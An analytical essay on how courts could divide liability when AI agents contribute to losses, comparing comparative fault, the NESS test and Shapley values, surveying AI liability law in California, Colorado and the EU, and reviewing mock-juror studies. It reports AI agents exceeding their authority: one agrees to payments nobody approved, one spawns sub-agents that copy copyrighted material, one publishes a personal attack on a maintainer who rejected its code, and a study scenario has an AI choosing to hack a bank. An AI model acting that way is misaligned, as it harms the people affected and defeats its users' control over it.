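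The rules work badly for the payments clerk, who reviews every draft. If a person working without the agent would have entered the right account number, the mistake was avoidable and the clerk bears no responsibility, despite approving the wrong draft without checking it. If that person would have made the same mistake, the clerk bears all of it. Responsibility for the whole $84,000 would depend on a guess about how well someone would have done without the software. The rules also do not divide responsibility between the AI and the designer.

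### One quantity or several?

Baron and colleagues argue that combining the different measures into one overall ranking would not save the idea that causation comes in degrees. They apply economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about combining voters' preferences, treating measures such as closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency as the voters. According to the theorem, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking respects unanimity, compares any two options without regard to a third, and doesn't let one voter determine every result.

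Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three things to rank, so it does not prevent a ranking of the clerk and the software company. It also assumes that the ranking method cannot compare amounts on one measure with amounts on another. If the method can, a weighted sum meets all of Arrow's conditions. But the facts of a transfer do not determine the weights, just as section 8 of the Restatement gives a jury no rule for weighing fault against causal strength.

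Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reply in *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026) that degrees of causation can exist and be useful without a unique measure. They cite many psychological studies in which people grade causes consistently. Baron and colleagues suspect that participants are reporting how sure they are that something was a cause. But in an experiment about businesses that dump waste, some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. In another set of studies, people rated each member of a team less causal when three had scored highly and one high score would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted these ratings closely.

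This evidence shows that ordinary people think of causation in degrees, but it doesn't show that any particular number is right for a court. Illari and colleagues themselves agree that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Braham and van Hees make the same point with an example in which soldiers wrongfully execute a prisoner of war on a junior officer's order while a senior officer stands by in silence. Their index gives the two officers equal causal shares, but the senior officer had the authority to stop the execution and is clearly more responsible.

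The clerk's four different figures are a reason to doubt that there is one true percentage of causation, but each figure is a definite quantity, and people who agree about what happened will calculate the same value for it. The disagreement is about which quantity to use, and the answer depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know which safeguard could have prevented the loss by itself might find Chockler and Halpern's degrees most useful. A court dividing a bill needs shares that add up to the bill. That still leaves three rules, under which the clerk's side would pay $56,000, $50,400 or $42,000 of the $84,000. Ferey and Dehez favour the Shapley value but leave room for other sharing rules.

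The Shapley value has an advantage when a case involves more than one loss. Suppose the clerk had also lost $6,000 in a separate mistake that involved neither checking agent. Braham and van Hees's index deals with whether an outcome happened, but one could extend it to money by averaging each party's additions equally over all coalitions and rescaling the results to the total loss. If that rule were applied to the combined $90,000, each software company would pay about $17,027. That is $227 more than its share of the $84,000 alone, and the extra would go towards a mistake in which its software had no part. A court could avoid this by separating the two losses first, as the Restatement requires. Under the Shapley value, each company would pay $14,000 whether the losses were separated or combined, because the Shapley value satisfies additivity.

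## When do the three methods agree, and when do they part?

Small changes to the misdirected transfer can make the three methods agree or disagree. In each of these five versions, the client loses $84,000. The firm pays for its clerk's fault. Each AI agent comes from a different software company, which pays for what its agent does. The jurors consider each software company three times as much at fault as the clerk.

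- Both needed: the agent drafts a transfer to the wrong account and the clerk approves it.
- Spare agent: as in the earlier case with two checking agents, an invoice is wrong through nobody's fault. The clerk gives the necessary approval, and both agents clear the transfer although one clearance would have been enough.
- Two routes: the invoice is wrong in the same way, but the clerk can release the money alone, and the two agents can release it by acting together. All three do so at the same moment.
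- Either enough: the clerk and a single agent can each release the money alone, and both do so at the same moment.
- Late order: the clerk and a single agent can each release the money alone. The clerk does so, and the agent's identical order reaches the bank a minute later, when the account is empty.

The table lists the amount for the clerk's side first, then the amount for each software company. The weighted Shapley values use the jurors' view of fault as weights.

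| Version | Causes under the NESS test | Fault percentages | Shapley value | Weighted Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Clerk and agent | $21,000; $63,000 | $42,000; $42,000 | $21,000; $63,000 |
| Spare agent | All three | $12,000; $36,000; $36,000 | $56,000; $14,000; $14,000 | $30,000; $27,000; $27,000 |
| Two routes | All three | $12,000; $36,000; $36,000 | $56,000; $14,000; $14,000 | $72,000; $6,000; $6,000 |
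| Either enough | Clerk and agent | $21,000; $63,000 | $42,000; $42,000 | $63,000; $21,000 |
| Late order | Clerk only | $84,000; $0 | $42,000; $42,000 | $63,000; $21,000 |

### When the formula returns the jury's own percentages

If the harm required every contributor's act, the weighted Shapley value just returns the fault percentages that the jurors put in as weights, because each contributor arrives last in a proportion of orders equal to its weight. This is true whether there are two contributors or ten.

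The spare agent breaks the match. As with the salmon pond, one can treat the loss as a sum of simpler losses: one that needs the clerk and agent A, plus one that needs the clerk and agent B, minus one that needs all three. The contributors to each simpler loss split it by their weights, which are 1 for the clerk and 3 for each agent:

- The clerk bears 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/7 = 5/14 of the loss. In dollars, that is $21,000 + $21,000 − $12,000 = $30,000.
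- Each agent bears 3/4 − 3/7 = 9/28 of it, which is $63,000 − $36,000 = $27,000.

Under comparative fault, the clerk has one part in seven of the total fault, so the clerk's side pays $84,000 × 1/7 = $12,000.

The $18,000 gap arises because the two methods treat the second agent differently. With one checking agent, the clerk's side would owe $21,000 under both. Under comparative fault, a second agent that makes the same mistake is another wrongdoer to share the bill, so the clerk's side pays less. Under the weighted Shapley value, adding that agent makes each agent replaceable while the clerk remains indispensable, so the clerk's side pays more. A firm that buys a second safeguard would therefore owe a larger share under the Shapley value when both safeguards fail, though it should also suffer fewer losses.

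Ferey and Dehez prove the match with the Restatement's two steps for successive injuries, and it also holds for harms that would not have happened without every wrongdoer. It does not hold here, where no part of the $84,000 can be traced to only some of the wrongdoers. The Restatement's first step therefore divides nothing, and the percentages apply to the whole sum.

A jury could still arrive at $30,000, because section 8 of the Restatement lets jurors consider the strength of each party's causal connection as well as the party's conduct. A judge who then used the jury's percentages as weights would count causation twice, because both the percentages and the potential damages would reflect it.

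### Necessary or sufficient, and the same two-thirds

The version with two routes copies the structure of Ferey and Dehez's railway bridge, where the minimal sufficient sets are the 6-unit weight alone and the two 3-unit weights together. (The article lists the three possible pairs instead, but those are the minimal sets for Paul's car.)

With equal weights, the clerk's share is two-thirds both here and in the spare-agent version, even though a careful clerk would have saved the money only in that version. With two routes, the clerk's act was enough by itself to send the money, but the agents would have sent it anyway.

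The shares are equal because the clerk adds the whole loss in two-thirds of the orders of arrival in both cases. With a spare agent, the clerk adds it except when arriving first, and with two routes, except when arriving last. In general, reading every order backwards turns necessary contributors into sufficient ones and leaves the Shapley shares unchanged. Sartorio saw no principled way to choose between closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency. The Shapley value avoids the choice by weighting the two equally, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a clerk who could have prevented the loss should pay more than one who could not.

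Fault weights do distinguish the two clerks, but with a perverse result. Heavily weighted contributors tend to arrive late, and when there are two routes to the harm, it has often already happened by then. The clerk has the least fault, so arrives last in only one-seventh of the weighted orders and bears six-sevenths of the loss, or $72,000.

The problem is clearest in the version where either act was enough, because the whole loss falls on whoever arrives first. The software company has three-quarters of the fault but arrives first only a quarter of the time, so it pays $21,000. If evidence emerged that it had behaved even worse, it would pay less. Reversing the rule so that heavily weighted contributors arrive early would fix this version, but the more careless party would then pay less when both acts were needed. The problem does not come up in Ferey and Dehez's example because they use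 equal weights for the two campfires, but anyone who adds fault to the Shapley value for overdetermined harms will face it.

### Why a share is usually zero only for a non-cause

Without fault weights, the NESS test and the Shapley value are closely related. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, point out that both depend on what an act adds in different hypothetical scenarios. An act passes the NESS test if it makes the difference in at least one scenario, while the Shapley value averages what the act adds over all of them.

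If the harm is all or nothing and adding a wrongdoer never prevents it, a contributor has a positive Shapley share exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

The proof is short. *Conditional Dichotomy of Boolean Ordered Promise CSPs* (2021), a paper in theoretical computer science, defines the Shapley value under these conditions as a probability: the chance that, in a random order, the contributor's arrival changes the outcome from no harm to harm. Two steps complete the argument:

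1. Suppose a contributor has a positive share. Then in some order its arrival turned no harm into harm. Take everyone who had arrived by then, and drop members one at a time as long as the rest remain sufficient. The contributor can never be among those dropped, because the others had caused no harm before it arrived, and a smaller group of them would cause none either. The group that remains is a minimal sufficient set that includes the contributor.
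2. Suppose instead that a contributor belongs to a minimal sufficient set. In some order the other members of the set arrive first and the contributor comes next, adding the whole loss. No other order can cancel this, because no arrival ever reduces the harm. The average is therefore positive.

With the spare agent, for example, the minimal sets are the clerk with agent A and the clerk with agent B, so all three contributors have a positive share. The result determines only whether a share is zero, not its size.

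The Shapley value also treats each contribution as indivisible. Suppose one company releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause the harm alone, and another adds 5. The second company belongs to no minimal sufficient set, so its Shapley share is zero. This matches Puppe's version of the NESS test, but Wright's version would count the second company as a cause despite its zero share.

A harm that varies in size can be divided into layers, each of which happens either in full or not at all. Lando and Schweizer describe two polluters, each of which alone would kill 70 of the fish in a river, while together they kill 100. If each alone would kill the same 70 fish, either polluter was enough for those 70 deaths and both were needed for the other 30. The polluters share responsibility for each layer equally, so each is responsible for 50 deaths.

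The same example shows why it matters to include overdetermined harm. Say each fish is worth $1 and either polluter could stop polluting for $49. Under the but-for test, each polluter would owe only for the 30 deaths its pollution added to the other's. The owner would recover $60 of the $100 lost, and neither polluter would spend $49 to avoid a $30 bill. Under the Shapley value, each would owe $50, which is just enough to make stopping worthwhile. Under the NESS test, both polluters caused all 100 deaths, so the owner can again recover the full $100.

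Lando and Schweizer prove that when parties act at the same time and only negligent ones must pay, any rule under which they cover the whole loss gives them the right incentive to take care, however they divide it. The NESS test and the Shapley value do equally well on that criterion. The proof assumes that each party can foresee what the other will do, so, as Lando and Schweizer acknowledge, it fits steady pollution better than rare accidents.

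### Acts that cancel each other

The two methods stop agreeing when an additional wrongdoer lessens the harm. Ferey and Dehez show this with a variation on the story of Paul's car, in which a force of 10 in either direction is enough to move the car and destroy it. A pushes with a force of 5, B pushes with 20, and C pulls the other way with 15. The net force is 10 in the direction of the push, so the car is destroyed.

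B or C alone would have destroyed the car, but without A their forces would have largely cancelled each other, so A's push was necessary. Yet A belongs to no minimal sufficient set, because every sufficient group that includes A also includes B or C, and either of them would have been enough alone.

The Shapley value gives each of the three one-third. A adds the loss in two of the six orders, those in which A arrives last. B and C each add it in three orders and remove it in one, a net of two out of six. C's share is hard to defend because C owes as much as B, even though the car moved in the direction of the push and C's pull was holding it back.

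No share is negative in that example, but a share can be negative when the forces are different. Suppose A and B each push with 13 and C pulls with only 9. C could not have moved the car alone. When C arrives second, the pull saves the car from the first pusher, but the other pusher then arrives and destroys it. C's share is minus one-third, and A and B have two-thirds each. If the car was worth $30,000, A and B would each pay $20,000, and C would receive $10,000 even though the pull was too weak to save the car.

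If C pulls with 15 instead, C's share is zero, even though C's pull alone would have destroyed the car. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) has a matching result for database queries. A fact with a non-zero Shapley value is always relevant to a query's answer, but a relevant fact can have a value of zero if it can count both for and against that answer. So when acts can cancel, a party with a zero share may still have played a part.

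In Lando and Schweizer's example, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, which would kill the patient, but a nurse carelessly fails to give it. The patient goes untreated and suffers a setback. They count the patient's death as a loss of 10 and the setback as a loss of 1. The doctor's error alone would have caused a loss of 10 and the nurse's alone a loss of 1, while together they caused a loss of 1. The doctor's error therefore adds 10 if counted first and 0 if counted second, so the doctor's share is the average, 5. The nurse's error adds 1 if counted first and −9 if counted second, so the nurse's share is −4.

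Since nobody expects a court to order the doctor to pay the nurse, Lando and Schweizer set negative shares to zero and limit the total to the actual loss. The doctor then owes 1 and the nurse nothing. Under the NESS test, as they apply it, the nurse instead owes everything, because the nurse's omission was enough for the setback and the doctor's error was not needed for it. One could object that the patient also went untreated because the doctor never prescribed the right drug. Lando and Schweizer have found no lawsuit of this kind.

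### The order that came too late

The late order meets both conditions for agreement, but the methods still disagree. Either the clerk's order or the agent's would have emptied the account on its own. The potential damage is therefore $84,000 for the clerk alone, the agent alone or both together, as it is when they release the money at the same moment. These figures depend only on the outcome, not on which order moved the money and which reached an empty account. Under the Shapley value, the software company therefore owes $42,000 for an order that moved no money.

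Under Wright's test, the agent's order is not a cause because the process it began never finished. Comparative fault follows this finding because the Restatement does not make parties pay for harm they did not cause, so the clerk's side owes the full $84,000.

Some researchers think both parties should be held responsible. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) disputes the common view that when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, only she is responsible for breaking it. It asks readers to replace them with two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, neither knowing of the other. Most people would condemn both assassins, but they may be condemning the attempts, which were equally wicked whichever bullet killed the victim. Compensation is different because it is for a loss, and a careless order that moved no money has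 not caused one.

The problem is harder when the second party never acts. Suppose a backup agent is set up to send any payment that the clerk has not sent by noon. The clerk sends the wrong transfer at eleven, and the backup does nothing. This case has the same structure as one where a trainee assassin fires while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee does not. In Beckers's formal version of the NESS test, the trainee's shot is a cause of the death and the supervisor's readiness is not.

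The Shapley value depends on what counts as the backup's act. If only the steps it took count, its potential damage is zero and the clerk's side pays everything. If its instructions count, the backup alone would have lost the money at noon, and each side pays $42,000. Mu and Najib define responsibility in terms of strategies, which specify what an agent would do in every situation. On their definitions, the idle backup's degree of responsibility is one-half. It also meets the condition they adapted from the NESS test, because its strategy alone guarantees the loss. A test that uses sufficient sets does not handle preemption unless it also requires the process to have run.

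### Finding the causes before dividing the bill

One fix is to apply the NESS test first and then use the Shapley value only among the causes it identifies. Courts follow the same order when they establish causation before comparing fault. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) suggests something similar for agents that restrict one another's movements. An algorithm first identifies which agents had a causal influence, and penalties could then be divided among them using Shapley values. This is meant to avoid both a gap, in which a group is responsible but no member is, and a "glut", in which too many agents are responsible.

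The repair works for the late order as long as the excluded act, the agent's order, is removed from the calculation. The clerk's side is then the only contributor and owes $84,000. If the agent's order were kept as a background condition, the money would be lost even with a careful clerk, so the clerk would add nothing to the loss and nobody would pay.

The car with the cancelling forces needs the opposite treatment, because C's pull determined how much pushing was needed and so has to stay in the calculation. A and B are the causes, since they moved the car in the direction it went, and C is not. But if we leave out C's pull, B's push of 20 is enough alone, so B pays for the whole car and A pays nothing, even though the car would have survived without A's push.

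One rule covers both cases by holding every other act fixed and counting a loss only if it would have come about by the process that actually occurred. The $84,000 loss that the agent's order would have caused does not count, because that order never moved any money, so the clerk's side bears full responsibility. Destruction by C's pull does not count either. With C still pulling, A and B were both needed to push the car over, so each bears half the responsibility. The description of the process should be no more detailed than this, or every trivial detail becomes part of the harm.

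Under the rule, someone has to establish which order emptied the account before calculating the potential damages on which the Shapley value depends. That causal finding cannot be derived from the formula.

A simpler idea is to use only the order in which events happened. Lando and Schweizer remark that when injurers act one after another, holding the first liable can be enough. That gives the right result for the late order but the wrong one for Pamela's death, because Claire's poison came first and David's shot killed her. Charging each party for what it added in the actual order also fails. When the agent drafts a wrong transfer and the clerk approves it, the draft comes first and adds nothing, so the clerk's side would pay the whole $84,000.

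The firm will still object to paying in full for the late order, because its client would have lost the money a minute later anyway. The company in *Dillon* succeeded with a similar argument, since the boy was already falling when its wires killed him, but no other wrongdoer was to blame for the fall. If the agent's late order could reduce what the firm owes, the client would bear the difference, because the software company did not cause the loss and owes nothing. The client would then be worse off for having been exposed to two careless parties instead of one, which is the result Owen refused to accept when two fires merged.

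## Who answers for the AI system's own contribution?

Every version of the $84,000 loss so far has relied on the assumption that a software company pays for whatever its agent does. The NESS test counts the wrong draft as a cause, and the Shapley value can assign it a share of the loss, but neither determines whose act the draft was. The agent cannot pay. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe AI systems as property under current law, with no rights or duties of their own, and Idaho and Utah have statutes that rule out legal personhood for them. An injured person has to sue someone behind the system, much as a person bitten by a dog sues its owner.

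### Four places to put the draft

A court could treat the agent in any of these ways:

- As a tool. The draft is part of what the clerk did with the software, so the firm answers for it.
- As a product. A maker answers for defects in what it sells, so the software company does.
- As something like an employee. The firm put the agent to work and answers for its mistakes, as it does for the clerk's.
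- As nobody's responsibility. The draft's share stays unassigned, and the client bears it.

The table gives equal-weight Shapley shares for a hasty clerk, with each party paying only its own share. The result also depends on whether the software company did something wrong itself, for instance by testing the agent carelessly.

| Who answers for the draft | Company tested carefully | Company tested carelessly |
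|---|---|---|
| Firm (tool or employee) | Firm $84,000 | Firm $42,000; company $42,000 |
| Company (product) | Firm $42,000; company $42,000 | Firm $42,000; company $42,000 |
| Nobody | Firm $42,000; client $42,000 | Firm $28,000; company $28,000; client $28,000 |

If the company that made the agent was careful, merging the agent with the firm that used it makes the firm pay for the whole loss, while merging it with the company halves what the firm pays. If the company was careless, it makes no difference which of the two the agent is merged with, because the loss would not have happened without a wrong by each of them.

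This holds only if the merging comes before the calculation. A court that first priced the approval, the testing and the draft at $28,000 each, and then gave the draft's share to one party, would make that party pay $56,000. Merging first seems better to me. The wrong draft was how the careless testing did its damage, and a separate share for it would charge for one failure twice. (The same choice matters more when one owner runs many agents.)

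Under joint and several liability, the firm would also have to pay the shares in the "nobody" row that fall on the client, because the firm's approval was a cause of the whole loss. Comparative fault usually hides the choice of who answers for the system's share, as it did in *Benavides*. Jurors who preferred to blame the software would be assigning a percentage to something that cannot pay it.

Treating the agent as a tool or as an employee gives the same result here only because the clerk was hasty. Suppose the error was so hard to spot that a careful clerk would have approved it, and the company had tested the agent properly. If the agent is a tool, nobody at the firm used it carelessly, so the firm owes nothing and the client loses $84,000. If the agent is like an employee, the firm owes the full $84,000 even though everyone who works there took care. A court would first have to find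 that the agent had been "careless", perhaps by considering whether a human bookkeeper who made the same error would have been.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to analyse such systems. The comparison is imperfect because agency law covers people who agree to act on someone else's behalf. Kolt also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work on software that acts at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret. That weakens the case for making the deployer pay. An employer can train or discipline a careless bookkeeper, but the payments firm can do little with an error-prone program except restrict it or switch it off.

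Roman law had an intermediate rule for enslaved people, whom it also denied legal personhood. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, a master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt, but when an enslaved person managed a fund, creditors could recover only up to its value. A modern equivalent would be a deposit to cover harm attributed to each AI agent. If the firm had set aside $30,000, then $12,000 of the draft's $42,000 share would go unpaid.

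### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the answer is sometimes "nobody". Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, the origin of what is now called the responsibility gap. Matthias argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", which undermines the usual grounds for holding either of them responsible. The machine is not responsible either, so nobody is responsible for some of the harms it causes.

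In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user made an innocent request and did not supervise the copying, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

One reply is that the argument requires too much foresight. The software company could have predicted that its agent would misread some invoices, though it could not have predicted this particular error. Yao credits the legal scholar Anat Lior with the general point that a type of failure can be foreseeable even when no single instance is. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but adds that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties who all had that duty.

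Another reply separates blame from payment, as vicarious and strict liability already do. Even if Matthias is right about moral responsibility, a legislature can still decide who pays.

Mukherjee and Chang instead propose tracing responsibility through the system to the people who shaped it. They would treat the goals it pursued as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for reasonable care, then trace each back to a developer, deployer or user. Suppose the client's usual account number was on file and the agent never compared it with the one on the invoice. The fault would be the company's if the company had built no such check, and the firm's if the firm had switched the check off to save time.

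These replies don't cover the case in which the company tested well, the clerk checked well and the money still went to the wrong account. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, but the same is true when a brake cable snaps from a flaw no inspection could have found. AI may make such cases more common, and someone still has to bear the loss.

### Could the agent itself be responsible?

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, fills the gap from the other side, with conditions that an AI system could meet. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. For causation, Beckers uses the Counterfactual NESS definition. The condition about belief holds if some alternative act satisfied either of these descriptions:

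- By the agent's own estimate, the alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
- It would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be a cause of it.

The second description covers overdetermined harms. If a marksman in a firing squad is certain that the others will hit the prisoner, firing does not make the death more likely, but the marksman could have avoided being a cause of it by not firing.

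Beckers gives priority to the likelihood of the outcome, whereas Braham and van Hees consider only the likelihood of being a cause. Beckers objects to their view with an example in which two assassins can set off a bomb. One thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will turn on a switch that would explode it. He turns on a second switch, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, he has a 40% chance of being a cause if he turns on his switch and a 60% chance if he leaves it off. Under Braham and van Hees's condition he is not responsible, although he knowingly made the explosion certain.

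Suppose the payment agent had estimated a 3% chance that its draft would send the money to the wrong account. Drafting nothing would have reduced that chance to zero, so the agent meets the condition about belief. Its draft was a cause of the loss, so the agent is responsible for the loss on Beckers's definition. Its degree of responsibility is the 0.03 by which it raised the probability of the loss, plus some fraction of the 0.03 by which it raised the probability of causing the loss. If that fraction is one-half, the degree is 0.045.

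This makes it very easy to count as responsible. Doing nothing would always have been safer, so any agent that sees some risk in a payment and sends it anyway is responsible if the payment goes wrong. Beckers accepts that this notion of responsibility is weak, and leaves the downsides of acting differently, and whether the act was wrong on balance, to a later judgment of blame.

The control condition is more contentious. Beckers assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. People who think moral responsibility requires free will, or an ability to understand reasons, will say that this assumes the point in dispute. A thermostat also acts by the correct operation of its mechanism, and Beckers's definition excludes it only because it has no beliefs. An AI system that met the definition would still have no money, so the definition could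 fill a gap in moral responsibility and still leave the client without compensation.

### California and Colorado

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that Senate amendments made this explicit.

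The software company therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, which is close to Matthias's argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that courts may struggle to apply foreseeability to systems that behave unpredictably, but the final act leaves that problem to the courts. The foreseeability defence would probably fail for a misread account number but might succeed for a stranger error. An AI system is neither a person nor, on the natural reading, an entity that can share fault, so the act seems to rule out the "nobody" row without choosing between the firm and the company.

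Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide fault among deployers and developers "based on their relative fault". The rule covers only discrimination suits under state law over decisions that an automated system materially influenced, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and replaces a 2024 law that Colorado never enforced in its original form. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the new act followed a federal executive order criticizing the earlier law and a federal lawsuit that led to a stay of its enforcement.

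Suppose a lender rejects applicants on the advice of a scoring system that discriminates by race. The developer is liable under the section only if the lender used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the lender bought a system for sorting customer complaints and used it to judge loan applications, the developer is not liable under the section.

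The section creates no new joint and several liability and leaves the existing rules on it unchanged. It also generally voids contract clauses that make the lender reimburse the developer for the developer's own part in unlawful discrimination, although either party may buy insurance. Without this rule, a developer with more bargaining power could accept 75% of the fault in court and then make its customer pay for all of it.

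None of this would help the payments client, since a misdirected transfer is not discrimination.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Manufacturers include any company that sells the product under its own name, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A deployer can therefore become a manufacturer by putting its own brand on an agent that another company built.

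When several of these companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several. The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes the victim because a third party's act helped cause the damage. Suppose an AI system that controls a family's heating proposes a dangerous setting, a technician at a monitoring company approves it without looking, and the resulting fire does €84,000 of damage to the home. If the system was defective, its manufacturer owes the family the full €84,000, and only the family's own fault could reduce that amount. National law determines how much, if any, the manufacturer can then recover from the monitoring company.

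Under a special rule, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that firm. If the victim then collects from the manufacturer, the manufacturer also bears the small firm's share.

One defence still leaves a version of the responsibility gap, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, that was still under its control.

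The payments client would get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury, and damage to property or data outside professional use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about banking agents. National contract and negligence law still apply to lost money. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back.

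### Where the agent left the task

Yao proposes to choose among the options one step at a time, by finding the point where the exchange between person and agent left the task that the person had authorised. The main evidence is the log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs and actions. A court would put four questions to it about the harmful step:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
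3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible or legally binding act, without asking for confirmation?

The answers put the step into one of four types, each with an existing legal comparison:

| What happened | Legal comparison | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person controlled every step | Ordinary tool | Maker, if the tool was defective or lacked warnings |
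| The person set the goal and the agent chose the means | Independent contractor | Maker or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| The agent gave advice and the person acted on it | Professional relying on a consultant | Maker if the interface hid its uncertainty, otherwise the person |
| The agent pursued a goal that nobody had given it | Employee who abandons the job for private business | Maker, without proof of fault |

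Yao compares Heyneman's agent to a contractor because it chose sponsorship as the way to get him the Davos appearance he wanted. Heyneman had not approved sponsorship, and the developer or deployer could be liable for letting the agent agree to large payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would bear part of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts.

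An episode can also change type partway through. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had authorised it to fix bugs and write blog posts, so at first it was choosing how to pursue an authorised goal. Yao thinks it moved towards a goal of its own when it responded to criticism of its code with an attack.

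In the payments case, the draft served the firm's goal of paying the invoice, and the agent asked for confirmation. The clerk then acted on the agent's output, so the consultant comparison applies, and the division of fault depends on what the screen showed. If it displayed the new account number with a warning that the number was unverified, most of the fault is the clerk's. If it showed only the payee's name, the fault lies with whoever designed the screen. If the agent had instead put the client's money into an investment that nobody had asked for, the company would answer for the whole $84,000.

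The legal comparisons are less exact than Yao suggests. When a human contractor does damage, the client may escape liability because the victim can sue the contractor. When an employee abandons the job, the victim can sue the employee. An AI agent cannot be sued, so Yao moves the liability to the developer, on the ground that the developer built a system able to act this way without checking with anyone. That is a reasonable basis for product liability, but it does not come from the rules about contractors or employees.

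Yao would also require developers to build in confirmation before risky acts, accurate displays of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and tamper-evident logs. Yao acknowledges that users may come to approve confirmation requests automatically, as the hasty clerk did. Nobody has yet tested the scheme against court decisions. It identifies who should answer for a step, but gives no percentages when both sides are at fault. A court that found the clerk's screen misleading would still have to decide how much of the $84,000 to shift from the firm to the company.

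## How do people and mock jurors divide blame between humans and AI?

In an American trial, jurors would decide how to divide the blame between humans and AI, and nobody would ask them to explain their decision. To learn how people divide blame, researchers have given volunteers invented cases in which a machine is one of the possible causes of the harm.

### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Every story ends with a hacker emptying hundreds of accounts at an invented bank. In the first experiment, a user named Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself that hacking is the best way. The 50 participants separately rated how much Henry and the AI had each caused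 the losses, from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 80.4 and Henry 42.2. The blame ratings were close to these, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Henry.

The later experiments changed the story one piece at a time, with a new group of roughly 50 to 80 people for each version. These are the average causal ratings:

| Version of the story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
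| Henry orders the hacking, AI does it | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| AI sets its own goal and hacks | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| AI orders the hacking, Henry does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| Henry asks, AI chooses, developer was careless | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Henry orders, AI hacks, developer knew the risk | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Henry asks, AI consists of a planner and a tool | 25.0 | 68.7 and 78.4 | |
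| Henry orders, AI consists of a planner and a tool | 88.7 | 51.8 and 56.7 | |

These ratings add up to 130 in the first row and 193 in the sixth, so they are not shares of a total, and Henry's 50.9 does not mean participants held him responsible for half the loss.

When Henry ordered the hacking, participants rated him higher than the AI, although the AI broke into the accounts in both versions. In an earlier experiment by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, with humans in both roles, participants generally rated the person who carried out the act higher. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little freedom to refuse. In the third version, Henry had only talked about his political ambitions, and the AI decided to hack because it wanted influence. The ratings were almost the same as when he had asked it for money and it had chosen the means itself.

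Henry, the human, got higher ratings than the AI did in the same role. When the AI was the hacker and Henry only asked for money, the AI got 79.5 and Henry got 50.9. When the roles were swapped, Henry got 92.7 and the AI got 27.4.

In the version with the careless developer, who had skipped adequate security tests, Henry also looked worse because he left the AI running unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Even so, his causal rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1, while the AI's did not change significantly. This is not strong evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. When Henry had ordered the hacking, adding a developer did not significantly change his causal rating or the AI's.

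Henry's rating fell most when participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. It halved, from 50.9 to 25.0, although he made the same request and the same accounts lost money. His rating did not fall in this way when he had ordered the hacking.

### Blamed more than which human?

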